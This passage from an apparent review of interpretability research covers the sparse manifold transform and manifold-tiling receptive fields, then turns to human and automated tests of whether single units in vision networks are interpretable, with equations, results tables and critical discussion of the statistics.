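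This already caused confusion when the work appeared at NIPS, a machine learning conference. In the published reviews (NIPS, 2018), one reviewer complained that the paper explained its approach "in heuristic and vague terms" and that its model of the data was unclear, since manifold learning normally assumes that the data points themselves lie near a manifold.

### Pooling the code so that video follows a straight path

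Let $\alpha_t$ be the list of all the units' activities for frame $t$. The linear step multiplies it by a pooling matrix $P$ to get a shorter list, $\beta_t = P\alpha_t$. Each column of $P$ gives one dictionary element a position in a new space, the embedding, and $\beta_t$ is the sum of the positions of the active elements, weighted by their activities. The matrix should satisfy

$$P\alpha_t \approx \tfrac12 P\alpha_{t-1} + \tfrac12 P\alpha_{t+1},$$

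so that each frame lies halfway between the frames before and after it. A video then follows a straight line at constant speed, at least over short stretches.

In the example of the moving bar, suppose $P$ has a single row, with weights 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the elements at those positions. A bar that moves from position 2 to 3 to 4 gives outputs of 2, 3 and 4, and the middle output is the average of the other two. With the same weights in a different order, such as 4, 1, 5, 2, 3, the outputs are 1, 5 and 2, and the middle output differs from the average of the other two by 3.5. So straightness favours weights that follow the order of the positions, even though the algorithm uses only the order in which units become active.

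To find $P$ for a whole video, Chen and colleagues minimise

$$\min_P \|PAD\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad PVP^T = I.$$

Each column of the matrix $A$ is one frame's code. The fixed matrix $D$ (unrelated to the distance $D$ used earlier) subtracts from each column half of the column before it and half of the column after it. Each column of $PAD$ is therefore the difference between one frame's column of $PA$ and the midpoint of the two neighbouring columns, and the objective is the sum of the squared lengths of these differences.

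The constraint $PVP^T = I$ rules out setting $P$ to zero, which would make every miss zero. Here $V$ is the covariance matrix of the code, which records how the units' activities vary together. Under the constraint, every output has a variance of 1 and no two outputs are correlated, so the outputs can't all shrink or all repeat the same information.

The problem has an exact solution. Write $W = PV^{1/2}$. The constraint then becomes $WW^T = I$, so the rows of $W$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the objective becomes the sum of $wQw^T$ over the rows $w$ of $W$, where

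$$Q = V^{-1/2}ADD^TA^TV^{-1/2}.$$

This sum is smallest when the rows are the eigenvectors of $Q$ with the smallest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches, by a factor called the eigenvalue.) If these eigenvectors are the columns of a matrix $U$, the solution is $P = U^TV^{-1/2}$. Each eigenvalue equals the total squared miss of the corresponding output, so ordering the eigenvalues from smallest to largest sorts the outputs from the straightest to the most bent.

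This objective draws on two older methods. Locally linear embedding describes each data point as a weighted average of its nearest neighbours, then finds a low-dimensional arrangement in which the same weights still approximately reconstruct each point. It must search the dataset for those neighbours, whereas in a video the neighbours of a frame are the frames before and after it. Slow feature analysis also learns from video, but it seeks outputs that change as little as possible from one frame to the next. It would penalise the outputs 2, 3 and 4 above for changing, while the transform penalises only changes in speed or direction.

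The exact solution needs all the data at once, ranks the outputs although there is no reason to rank them, and tends to make each output draw on units from the whole manifold. Chen and colleagues therefore also give a version that learns from small batches and adds a sparsity penalty on the entries of $P$. The penalty encourages each output to draw on units from only one region.

This choice matters for the hypothesis about interpretable units. An output with weights 1 to 5 responds at every position and more strongly towards one end, like unit C in the earlier example of eight images on a line. A localised output behaves like unit A. Broad outputs can also produce straight paths, so making outputs compact requires an extra penalty.

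### Recovering several points on a disc

A single output with weights 1 to 5 is enough to locate one bar but not two. Bars at positions 1 and 5 give a total of 6, and so do bars at positions 2 and 4. A second output whose weights are the squared positions distinguishes the two pairs, with totals of 26 and 20. But the squared output is less straight. When a bar moves one position per frame, the output at each frame is 1 below the midpoint of its values in the previous and next frames. Adding outputs therefore makes it possible to recover more points but reduces straightness.

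Chen and colleagues demonstrate this on a disc with 300 landmarks. They generated many short sequences of a point moving across the disc in a straight line, each with a random starting position and velocity. They wrote each position as a weighted combination of nearby landmarks, which gives a code with 300 entries, nearly all zero. They then minimised the objective above with 21 rows in $P$.

Each row assigns a number to every landmark, so it can be drawn as a pattern on the disc. The patterns resembled the Zernike polynomials, a family of functions used in optics to describe lens errors. The second and third rows were ramps in two perpendicular directions. Together they give the coordinates of a single point, and classical manifold learning would keep only these two rows. The later rows varied more finely across the disc.

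The test was to place four points on the disc at once, compute the 21 outputs, and try to get the points back. This means finding 300 activities from 21 numbers, which is impossible in general but can work if most of the activities are zero. The recovered code is

$$g(\beta) = \arg\min_{\alpha \ge 0} \|\beta - P\alpha\|^2 + \lambda\, z^T\alpha,$$

where $z$ contains the lengths of the columns of $P$. This is the sparse coding problem again, with $P$ in the role of the dictionary.

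The recovery was approximate, with four clusters of activity reappearing slightly shifted from their original positions. Chen and colleagues conjecture that such a shift in an image would leave it looking much the same.

Chen and colleagues take the number of rows needed to be proportional to $h \log N$, where $h$ is the number of points to recover and $N$ is the number of landmarks. This scaling comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. For four points and 300 landmarks, $h \log N$ is about 23, close to the 21 rows they used. Doubling the number of points would double this value, but doubling the number of landmarks would raise it only to about 26. The transform therefore relies on patches having few components, just as superposition relies on few features being present at once.

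### Results on natural video

The video, about 53 minutes at 90 frames per second, came from a head-mounted camera worn by someone walking around a college campus. Chen and colleagues shrank the frames to 128 by 128 pixels to reduce motion between frames, and evened out the strength of coarse and fine detail. From 20-by-20-pixel patches they learned a dictionary of 4,000 elements, ten times the number of pixels in a patch, and allowed only positive activities. The matrix $P$ then reduced the 4,000 activities to 200 outputs.

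"The Sparse Manifold Transform" shows results for a sequence of 80 frames, a little under a second of video. Individual units in the sparse code flicker on and off, while the 200 outputs change smoothly. This smoothness is expected, because the algorithm chose $P$ to produce it, but no linear step could have produced it if the sparse code changed erratically as things moved. The frames could also be approximately reconstructed from the outputs, by first recovering the sparse code and then adding up the dictionary elements. This is more telling than the smoothness, because the detail of each frame would have been lost if $P$ had merely blurred the code over time. The evidence for smoothness comes from a plot of this sequence rather than a summary over many.

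Measurements of the dictionary give more direct evidence that the transform finds the manifold of elements. Chen and colleagues called two elements close in the embedding if their columns of $P$ point in similar directions. For each of the 500 elements that a simple bar shape fitted best, they found the nine nearest neighbours in the embedding and the nine nearest by pixel values. Neighbours in the embedding were on average more alike in length and orientation than neighbours by pixel values.

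This is probably because pixel values don't reliably indicate how elements are related. Two thin vertical bars a few pixels apart don't overlap, so by pixel values they are no more alike than a vertical bar and a horizontal one in opposite corners. In a video, however, the same edge often moves from one vertical bar to the other. The comparison covers only an eighth of the dictionary, and the selection favoured elements that length and orientation describe well, so it doesn't show whether the embedding also organises elements with less regular shapes.

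The transform can be applied again to its own outputs. In a second layer with 3,000 elements, many of the learned patterns were curves, corners, textures or larger blobs. In a three-layer network, Chen and colleagues set two third-layer elements to half strength. The resulting picture contained features shifted to new places, whereas averaging the two elements' pictures pixel by pixel superimposes them. Images could still be roughly reconstructed from the third layer.

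These results concern the geometry of the dictionary and the smoothness of the code. Chen and colleagues describe the model as interpretable, but they didn't ask people to predict which patches would activate a unit, or measure the distances between the patches that do. Their claim that the second layer contains "corners" is based on their own interpretation of the pictures.

### Neighbours from the same image

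The original paper can give the impression that the transform needs video. Chen, Yun and colleagues (2022), in *Minimalistic Unsupervised Representation Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform*, showed that it only needs some definition of which patches are neighbours, and used patches from the same still image. They also simplified the objective. Instead of asking each patch to lie halfway between two others, they minimised the distances between neighbours,

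$$\min_P \sum_i \sum_{j \in n(i)} \|P\alpha_i - P\alpha_j\|^2,$$

where $n(i)$ is the set of neighbours of patch $i$, under the same kind of constraint as before.

Under this objective, two pictures can end up near each other because they share a context, even if no smooth movement turns one into the other. For example, two pictures of an animal's leg may look very different, but both tend to occur in images that also contain grass and an animal's body, so the objective pulls both towards the same places.

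Chen, Yun and colleagues make the same point with text, using words in place of patches and treating nearby words as neighbours. The word "raccoon" often occurs next to "American" and "population", but the words closest to it in the embedding were words like "squirrels", "rabbits" and "wolves", which rarely occur next to it. By this standard, two images can be close even if they look nothing alike.

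The best definition of a neighbour depended on the images. For MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, accuracy was slightly higher when only patches within three pixels of each other counted as neighbours (99.3%) than when all patches in a digit did (98.9%). For CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, widening the range from four pixels to the whole image raised accuracy from 78.0% to 79.4%. Chen, Yun and colleagues suggest that patches of digits lie close to a smooth manifold. Four outputs per patch were enough for 98.8% accuracy on MNIST. They argue that in photographs it matters more which things occur together.

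To get these accuracies, they cut each image into overlapping 6-by-6-pixel patches, computed a sparse code and its pooled outputs for every patch, and averaged the outputs over small regions. They then classified each test image by the labels of the 30 training images with the most similar outputs. For comparison, they trained deep networks without labels using SimCLR and VICReg, two methods that make a network give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image.

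| Colour treatment of the CIFAR-10 training images | Sparse manifold transform | SimCLR | VICReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original colours | 81.1% | 68.3% | 70.2% |
| Greyscale only | 78.9% | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| Original and greyscale | 83.2% | 85.7% | 83.7% |
| Full colour distortion | not tried | 90.1% | 91.1% |

These scores date from 2022 and are now of historical interest. The images measure 32 by 32 pixels, and the method had not been scaled up to ImageNet. The deep networks scored higher than the transform once they could train on images with distorted colours, and Chen, Yun and colleagues found no straightforward way to add such distortions to the transform. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred kinds of object. The transform scored 53.2% on the original colours, against about 32% for both deep networks, which rose to 63.7% and 65.4% with full distortion.

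A more lasting result comes from removing or replacing parts of the method. With 8,192 dictionary elements and the original colours, the full method reached 79.4% on CIFAR-10 with 500 outputs per patch. When Chen, Yun and colleagues replaced the pooling step with principal components analysis, which also reduces the code to 500 numbers but doesn't use information about which patches are neighbours, accuracy fell to 59.9%. The sparse code without any reduction reached about 75%. So sparse activity accounts for most of the accuracy in this test, and information about which patches belong together raises it further. However, the test measures how well the outputs separate kinds of object, which a population of units can do even if no single unit has a clear meaning.

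Chen, Yun and colleagues also show that the objective of VICReg, with slightly simplified penalties, has the same form as that of the sparse manifold transform, although VICReg uses a deep network instead of a sparse code and a matrix. This suggests that such methods share the principle of bringing neighbours together while keeping the outputs varied, whether or not their units are sparse.

### Later work on straight paths and neighbourhoods

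Other researchers have kept the aim of straight paths but dropped the sparse code. *Learning predictable and robust neural representations by straightening image sequences* (2024) describes a deep network trained to straighten sequences of moving and changing digits. Once a path is straight, extending the line predicts the next frame. The network's linear operations all made the paths straighter, while the steps that set negative values to zero usually bent them. Similarly, the sparse manifold transform's non-linear sparse step makes the code jump, and its linear step straightens it.

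*Chirality in Action* (2025) applies the same idea to whole videos. It maps the features of successive frames to points along a line and uses the line to describe how the scene changes. *Unsupervised Representation Learning from Sparse Transformation Analysis* (2024) applies sparsity to the change between frames instead of to the image, assuming that a few learned patterns of flow account for each change.

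In *Manifold Transform by Recurrent Cortical Circuit Enhances Robust Encoding of Familiar Stimuli*, Wang, Niu and Lee (2024) connect the transform to the visual cortex. They fed sparse codes into a model of V1 in which neurons excite and inhibit each other, and let the excitatory connections change as they repeatedly presented the same images. Both lifetime and population sparseness increased. About a tenth of the neurons changed their response to a given image, and most of those responded more weakly.

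In a further simulation with ten images and noisy copies of them, training moved the response to each noisy copy closer to the response to its clean original, relative to the responses to the other images. In this model, activity therefore became sparser as neighbourhoods became better preserved. But the neighbours were only copies of the same picture with random black and white pixels added, which is a much narrower kind of similarity than that between two photographs of dogs.

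### Units that tile a manifold of images

*Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks* (Sengupta, Tepper and colleagues, 2018), published in the same year as the transform, comes closer to the claim that an interpretable unit responds to images from one small region of the manifold. It starts from neurons that each respond to a small range of some quantity, such as place cells in the rodent hippocampus, which fire when the animal is in a particular location. Together, such neurons cover the whole range with overlapping receptive fields, like tiles on a roof. In this theory, the points on the manifold are the inputs themselves, which can be whole images.

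Sengupta and colleagues asked what objective would lead a network to develop such units. Let $x_t$ be an input and $y_t$ the list of the units' responses to it. In one form, the network maximises

$$\sum_{t,t'} (x_t\cdot x_{t'} - c)\,(y_t\cdot y_{t'}),$$

where no response can be negative and the overall strength of the response to each input is limited. The product $x_t\cdot x_{t'}$ measures how similar two inputs are, and $c$ is a threshold.

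The sum grows when the same units respond to two inputs that are more similar than the threshold, and shrinks when the same units respond to two that are less similar. Responses cannot be negative, so the overlap between the responses to two inputs falls to its minimum of zero only when no unit responds to both. Each unit therefore adds most to the sum when it responds to inputs that are mostly similar to each other.

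The ban on negative responses is essential. A related objective without it leads to principal components analysis. For inputs arranged in a ring, the units would then respond like the sine and cosine of the angle, which are zero at only two points each. With the ban, Sengupta and colleagues derived the response of a unit to an input at angle $\theta$,

$$u(\theta) = A\,\big[\cos(\theta - \phi) - \cos\psi\big]_+,$$

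where $A$ is a constant and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ sets negative values to zero. The unit responds most strongly at its preferred angle $\phi$ and falls silent at a distance of $\psi$ on either side. Different units have the same shape of response around different preferred angles.

The threshold controls both the units' lifetime sparseness and the spread of their responses on the manifold. With a threshold of 0, the formula gives units that respond over half the ring, and their Treves-Rolls ratio is 0.41. With a threshold of about 0.45, they respond over a third of the ring, and the ratio falls to 0.27. In this theory, units respond to few images because they respond only to similar ones. But a unit can also respond to few images that aren't similar, as unit B on the line showed.

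The derivation covers highly symmetric manifolds (a ring, a sphere and the set of all rotations in three dimensions), but simulations suggest that the result is more general. Localised units also appeared when Sengupta and colleagues deformed the ring into the outline of a rabbit, and when they spread the inputs unevenly around it. As they gathered the inputs into four tight clusters, the units gradually stopped overlapping and sorted the inputs into separate groups.

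They also tried real images, including 100 photographs of a teapot from different angles, each a list of 23,028 numbers. Using a variant of the objective, they obtained units that each responded to a limited range of viewing angles. Another set contained handwritten zeros, and the units divided up the range of shapes, which differed in features such as slant and elongation.

Later studies obtained similar results with other networks. *A Spiking Neural Network with Local Learning Rules* (2019) used 71 images of a shoe rotated in 5-degree steps, and the network's 100 units tiled the rotation angles. *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026) reports localised units on four synthetic datasets made of rings, clusters and rabbit-like shapes. *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019) compares tiling to soft clustering, in which an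 input can belong to several clusters to different degrees.

All of these datasets are far simpler than natural photographs. When a teapot turns, its pixels change gradually, so images with similar pixel values usually show it from similar angles. Two photographs of dogs, however, can have very different pixel values, so preserving pixel similarity would not lead a network to represent both with the same unit.

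Sengupta and colleagues show that localised units are the best solution for a particular objective, and that a network with biologically plausible learning rules can find that solution. They don't establish that the brain uses such an objective. One NIPS (2018) reviewer objected that the paper presents as fact the hypothesis that receptive fields tile low-dimensional manifolds. The paper also didn't test whether people could interpret the units, although a unit for one range of teapot angles would probably be easy to describe.

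Each unit of this kind represents only part of the teapot's full turn, so many are needed to represent all of it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) applies this reasoning to artificial networks and suggests that many localised features might together represent one continuous concept. A later section discusses this possibility and block-sparse methods, which represent such a concept with a group of units.

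## Human tests of single units in vision models

The direct way to test whether a unit is interpretable is to ask people to predict its responses. For years, researchers relied instead on their own impressions of feature visualisations, synthetic images that an algorithm adjusts step by step to activate a unit as strongly as possible. Many published examples looked meaningful, but some were hand-picked, and it was unclear how well they represented the other units in a network.

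*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people could predict which photographs activate a channel of GoogLeNet, an early deep network for classifying photographs. Participants saw reference images that activated the channel most and least, then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. They were right 92% of the time when the references were photographs and 82% when they were feature visualisations. Without references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

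People who had worked with such networks did no better than lay people. Channels that other researchers had singled out as interpretable scored slightly but not significantly higher than randomly chosen ones. One reason may be that the task was easy for most channels. Borowski and colleagues wanted an upper bound on how much the references could help, so they took the new photographs from the extremes of each channel's responses.

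### Nine models and 76,000 answers

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, applied the task to nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million captioned images with a method called CLIP, and the researchers compared them with networks of the same design trained on about a million ImageNet photographs.

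In a convolutional network, a channel applies one filter at every position in the image, which gives a grid of responses called a feature map. The researchers treated each channel as a unit and used the average of its feature map as its response. They drew 84 units at random from each network, choosing a layer first so that layers with many channels wouldn't dominate the sample.

Each trial showed nine strongly activating reference images on one side of the screen, nine weakly activating ones on the other, and two query images in the middle. Participants had to say which query image better matched the strongly activating set, so they didn't need to know anything about neural networks. To build the trials, the researchers ranked the images in ImageNet's training set by the unit's response. The top 180 became references and the next 20 became queries, so all the strongly activating images came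 from the top 0.02% of the training set. The researchers chose the weakly activating images in the same way from the bottom of the ranking.

The participants were crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each completed 40 real trials, each about a different unit, and five obvious ones as attention checks. The researchers recruited until 63 people had passed the checks in each condition, which gave 30 answers per unit. They collected 133,310 trials and accepted 76,000. The experiment cost about $12,000, mostly in pay. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000.

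With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for all nine networks, and most differences between them weren't significant. There had been some reason to expect larger networks to do better, because a network with more units could give more features a unit of their own and rely less on superposition. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, the newest designs, scored lower than GoogLeNet. Feature visualisations helped less than photographs in every network where the researchers tried them.

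Accuracy fell sharply when the query images were less extreme. For ResNet-50 and its CLIP-trained counterpart, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same reference images but took the queries from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's responses. People did much worse even at the 99th percentile, where an image activates the unit more than 99% of all images do, so what they had learned from the references applied only to the very strongest responses. Units that were easy in the original task were not always easy in this one.

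The harder trials would be unfair if a unit's strongest responses came from a separate group of images. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore plotted the responses of 15 GoogLeNet units and found a single peak with a smooth tail for each. This is only partly reassuring because the harder trials used other networks. The images along a smooth tail may also show different things. A unit could respond strongly to cats and somewhat less to cars, with no gap between the two sets of responses.

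Very sparse units are a particular problem for the harder trials. Suppose a unit responds only to dogs, and 1% of the images show dogs. The image at the 95th percentile of activation then has no dog in it, so people can only guess, although the unit is perfectly interpretable.

### Did sparser units score higher?

The networks differed little on average, but units within the same network differed a lot. In an appendix, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether sparseness explains these differences. They reasoned that a unit that rarely fires probably responds to one particular feature, which people might find easier to recognise.

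They calculated two measures of sparsity on ImageNet's validation set. Pixelwise sparsity is the fraction of positions in a unit's feature map where the response is zero or less, averaged over the images. Channelwise sparsity is the fraction of images for which no position in the map has a positive response. It is closer to lifetime sparseness because it counts images. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with human accuracy, where a positive value means that people understood sparser units better.

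| Network | Pixelwise sparsity | p | Channelwise sparsity | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | −0.13 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| DenseNet | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.34 | < 0.01 |
| ResNet | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Robust ResNet | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| CLIP ResNet | 0.31 | < 0.01 | 0.40 | < 0.01 |
| WideResNet | −0.13 | 0.23 | −0.10 | 0.36 |
| ViT | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| CLIP ViT | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
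| ConvNeXt | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.36 |

The pixelwise relation is weak, as Zimmermann and colleagues say, but they go too far in calling it non-significant, since two of its nine correlations have p-values below 0.05. They report no strong relation for the channelwise measure, though eight of its nine correlations are positive and three have p-values of about 0.01 or less. The nine channelwise correlations average 0.18, with a standard error of about 0.04 given 84 units per network, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

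The data therefore suggest a small effect in the expected direction, but it is too small to be of much use. A correlation of 0.18 corresponds to about 3% of the variation in ranked accuracy. If interpretability depended mostly on rarity, the correlation should be far higher.

### Why the relation is so weak

Noise in the human data is one possible reason. If people's true accuracy on a unit is 80%, an estimate from 30 answers has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), simulated this noise and estimated that it limits any predictor's correlation with the human scores to about 0.82. Without noise, the average correlation of 0.18 would rise only to about 0.22.

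A ceiling effect could also hide a relation, because the task can't rank units that everybody gets right, although average accuracy of about 80% left plenty of room for differences. The published dataset includes the answers to the harder trials, so researchers could recalculate the correlations for the two networks concerned if they allow for the disadvantage to very sparse units.

The size of the feature map is a more serious problem for the channelwise measure. If each position independently has a 1% chance of a positive response, a 7 by 7 map is completely inactive for 61% of images, while a 56 by 56 map is practically never completely inactive. ResNet-50 has maps of both sizes, with the large ones in its early layers, so the measure partly reflects a unit's depth in the network. In the CLIP-trained ResNet, which has the highest correlation in the table, people also understood units in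 later layers better. Depth might therefore account for some of that correlation, and reanalyzing the existing data while controlling for depth could show how much.

Averaging over the map could also have obscured what a unit detects. In a map of 14 by 14 positions, a response of 10 at a single position gives an average of 0.05, while a faint response of 0.1 everywhere gives 0.1. A photograph full of a vaguely relevant texture would then rank above one with a small but perfect example of the feature, which would make units with concentrated activity harder to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel correlated accuracy with the local contrast of the feature maps. Five of the seven correlations were negative, but only the one for ResNet-50 (−0.24) had a p-value below 0.05. A proper test would rank images by the strongest response in the map and repeat the experiment with new participants.

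The task also uses only images from the two ends of a unit's activation range. Unit C in the earlier example is not sparse by any measure, but it would pass easily because its strongest and weakest responses are to images at opposite ends of the line. The test is much the same for a unit that is active for half of all photographs as for one that is active for 1% of them, because the strongly activating images come from the top 0.02% in both cases.

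The weakly activating images can also affect the result. Many of the tested units can have negative responses, and the images with the most negative responses may share an obvious feature. A participant who recognises that feature in one query image can choose the other without understanding what activates the unit. Both sparsity measures treat all negative responses alike, so they can't capture this. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) avoided the problem in a later experiment by having participants either click where they expected a feature to appear in a new image or describe the feature in their own words. Neither task includes a second image to rule out.

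The most basic problem is that both measures, like the sparseness measures described earlier, ignore which images caused the responses, even though human accuracy depends on this. The 2023 dataset includes the images, so researchers can also test measures that compare images. Klindt and colleagues used the human answers to validate their interpretability index.

### Replacing the participants

The machine interpretability score, which Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel introduced in 2024, keeps the two-choice task but replaces the person with DreamSim, a perceptual similarity measure. DreamSim combines several vision networks, adjusted to match human judgements of which images look alike.

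Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating reference images, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two query images. The similarity $s(q,E)$ of a query image to a set is its average similarity to the images in the set. The predicted probability of a correct choice is

$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+)\big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The constant $\alpha$ sets how confident the choices are, and the researchers fitted it to the human scores of 5% of the units. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

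The expression in square brackets is the similarity within the two groups minus the similarity between them. A unit therefore scores well if its most activating images resemble each other, its least activating images resemble each other, and the two groups look different. This criterion is close to the newer version of the hypothesis, applied to the extremes of a unit's responses.

For example, suppose related images have a similarity of 0.6, unrelated ones have 0.3, $\alpha$ is 10, and the least activating images are unrelated to each other and to everything else. If a unit's most activating images all show dogs, the bracket is 0.3 and $p$ is 0.95. If half show bridges and half show soup, the average similarity of a new bridge to the references is 0.45, so the bracket is 0.15 and $p$ is 0.82. The polysemantic unit scores lower but still well above chance. A person might do better, because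 a single bridge among the nine references is enough to recognise the match. So neither version of the task is a strict test of whether a unit responds to only one kind of thing.

Zimmermann and colleagues compared the score with the human answers from 2023. The correlation was 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across individual units, where it was close to the limit set by noise. Using LPIPS instead of DreamSim to measure similarity lowered the correlation for individual units to 0.50.

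They also tested the score on units that no participant had seen. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then ran the human task with 236 new participants. The high groups had an average score of 0.99 in both networks, and the low groups averaged 0.63 and 0.59. Human accuracy was close to these values, and the correlation across units was 0.85.

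This is good evidence that the score can replace human participants in this task, but weaker evidence that closeness on the manifold makes units interpretable in general, because the task consists of matching images that look alike. If the images that activate a unit most strongly share something that DreamSim doesn't capture and participants don't notice, the unit gets a low score in both the automated and human tests.

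Without participants, the researchers could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimate that doing this with people would have cost over a billion dollars. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.54). Wider layers scored higher, which would be expected if extra units reduce superposition, although width may be correlated with other properties such as depth.

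In a ResNet-50, the average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns detectors for simple features such as colour, and later replaces them with detectors for more complex features. If so, a unit that detects blue can score highly even though it responds to many photographs.

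The score depends only on images and a unit's responses to them, so it also works for biological neurons. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) applies it to recordings of 58 inferior temporal cortex neurons from one macaque and 110 from another, each tested on 3,200 images.

The 2024 study covers 70 million units but provides little evidence about sparsity, because it doesn't relate the score to the units' lifetime sparseness. Its only direct evidence comes from a small experiment with sparse autoencoders, in which training imposes the sparsity. On one ResNet-50 layer, the average score rose from 0.892 to 0.916 as the number of active latents fell from 233 to 99, and then hardly changed down to 35. On a GoogLeNet layer that already scored 0.912, the autoencoders brought no clear benefit. *From What to How* (2025) reports the opposite relation for sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP, where latents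 that were active for more ImageNet images tended to score higher on an automatic measure of clarity.

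## Plotting a unit's activity on a map of natural images

In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Klindt and colleagues tested the newer version of the hypothesis by arranging small photographs on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones near each other, and colouring each photograph by how strongly a unit responded to it. They concluded that more interpretable units are active over a smaller part of the map. The number of zero responses had been only weakly related to human accuracy, so a clear relation between accuracy and position on the map would be an important result.

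### An index built from five images

The test needed a score for interpretability that didn't require new participants. The interpretability index of a unit is the average similarity of the five images that activate it most. For a unit or direction $u$ with most activating images $x_1$ to $x_M$,

$$II(u) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \mathrm{sim}(x_j, x_k), \qquad M = 5.$$

The sum has 25 terms, including five that compare an image with itself. A true average would divide by $M^2$, but a constant factor doesn't change how the units rank. The main similarity measure is LPIPS, which gives a distance. The published index values are slightly below zero, presumably because the similarity is the negative of this distance. In that case, values closer to zero mean more similar images.

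Klindt and colleagues checked LPIPS against the human answers that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had collected for ImageNet networks. In each trial, a simple model compared both query images with the nine strongly activating references and chose the query with the closest match. They measured how well the model's choices agreed with the participants' using the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The highest AUC for ResNet-50 was 0.71, in the two earliest of the four layers they tested. Agreement was worse in the later layers, and early layers also did best in GoogLeNet and the CLIP-trained ResNet. Later layers often respond to things that look different but belong to the same category, which LPIPS may not capture.

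This check supports LPIPS as a rough model of people's choices about early layers. It is weaker evidence for the index, which uses five images instead of nine, averages over all pairs instead of taking the best match, and involves no query image. Klindt and colleagues preferred the index to the model's accuracy because the accuracy was often at its maximum and took longer to compute. They then applied the index to a network whose units no participant had judged, a ResNet-50 trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

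### Clusters of activity as units

The units on the map came from layer 1 of this network, an early layer with 256 channels. Each image gives a list of 256 activations, one per channel, averaged over the positions in the feature map. Klindt and colleagues used K-means to group these lists into 256 clusters, which they compared with the 256 neurons. K-means starts with $K$ centres, assigns every list to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its lists, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Each final centre, or centroid, is also a list of 256 numbers, so it can serve as a direction.

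Each image belongs to exactly one cluster, so cluster membership has the highest possible population sparseness. With 256 clusters, the average cluster contains 0.4% of the images, so its lifetime sparseness is also high. Both follow from the clustering algorithm, so they provide no information about the network.

The clusters had a mean index of −0.0159, in arbitrary units, which was better than the neurons and better than directions from principal components analysis and two related methods. Klindt and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders of several sizes and penalty strengths. The best of these had a mean index of −0.0188, higher than the neurons but lower than the clusters. Using 128 or 512 clusters instead of 256 made little difference.

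They also split the neurons into a more interpretable half and a less interpretable half, and clustered each half's activity separately. The clusters from both halves scored about equally well. Neurons with a poor index can therefore carry information that becomes interpretable when the neurons are combined, as one would expect from superposition.

The comparison with sparse autoencoders favours K-means because the index measures something close to what K-means optimises. K-means groups images that produce similar activity in an early layer, and LPIPS measures how similar images are by the activity they produce in another trained network. A sparse autoencoder optimises the reconstruction of each activity pattern from several latents, so two images can share a latent and differ in everything else. Human judgements of both sets of directions would make a fairer comparison.

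Some evidence suggests that the clusters' advantage doesn't depend on LPIPS alone. The simple model also predicted clusters' responses better than neurons' responses when it compared images by average colour or by category label. The advantage persisted on harder trials with less extreme images, although accuracy fell for both clusters and neurons. The advantage was largest for colour and smallest for labels, so the clusters in this layer improve on neurons mostly for simple visual properties.

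Even adding two neurons can help. For every pair in the layer (32,640 pairs), Klindt and colleagues put both neurons' responses on the same scale and added them. They defined the synergy of the pair as

$$\text{Synergy}(a,b) = II(a+b) - \max[II(a), II(b)].$$

Most pairs had negative synergy, but a good fraction had positive synergy, including some whose responses were uncorrelated. The most interpretable neurons gained least from being paired. Klindt and colleagues take this to mean that adding another neuron dilutes a representation that is already clear. However, the synergy formula subtracts the better neuron's index, so neurons with a high index would tend to have low synergy even if the index of each sum were random.

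Neurons whose responses rose and fell with the average of the other neurons had a lower interpretability index than neurons that were active when the others were quiet. This result bears more directly on sparse activity, though it relates interpretability to how active the other neurons are when a neuron fires, not to how often it fires.

### Drawing the map

To draw the map, Klindt and colleagues used t-SNE, a method that turns a table of distances into positions in two dimensions. For each image $i$, it converts the distances $d_{ij}$ to the other images into probabilities,

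$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

Near images get high probabilities and distant ones get practically none. The user chooses a number called the perplexity, and the algorithm adjusts the width $\sigma_i$ for each image until the probabilities cover effectively that many neighbours. If $y_i$ is the position of image $i$ on the map, each pair of positions also gets a weight,

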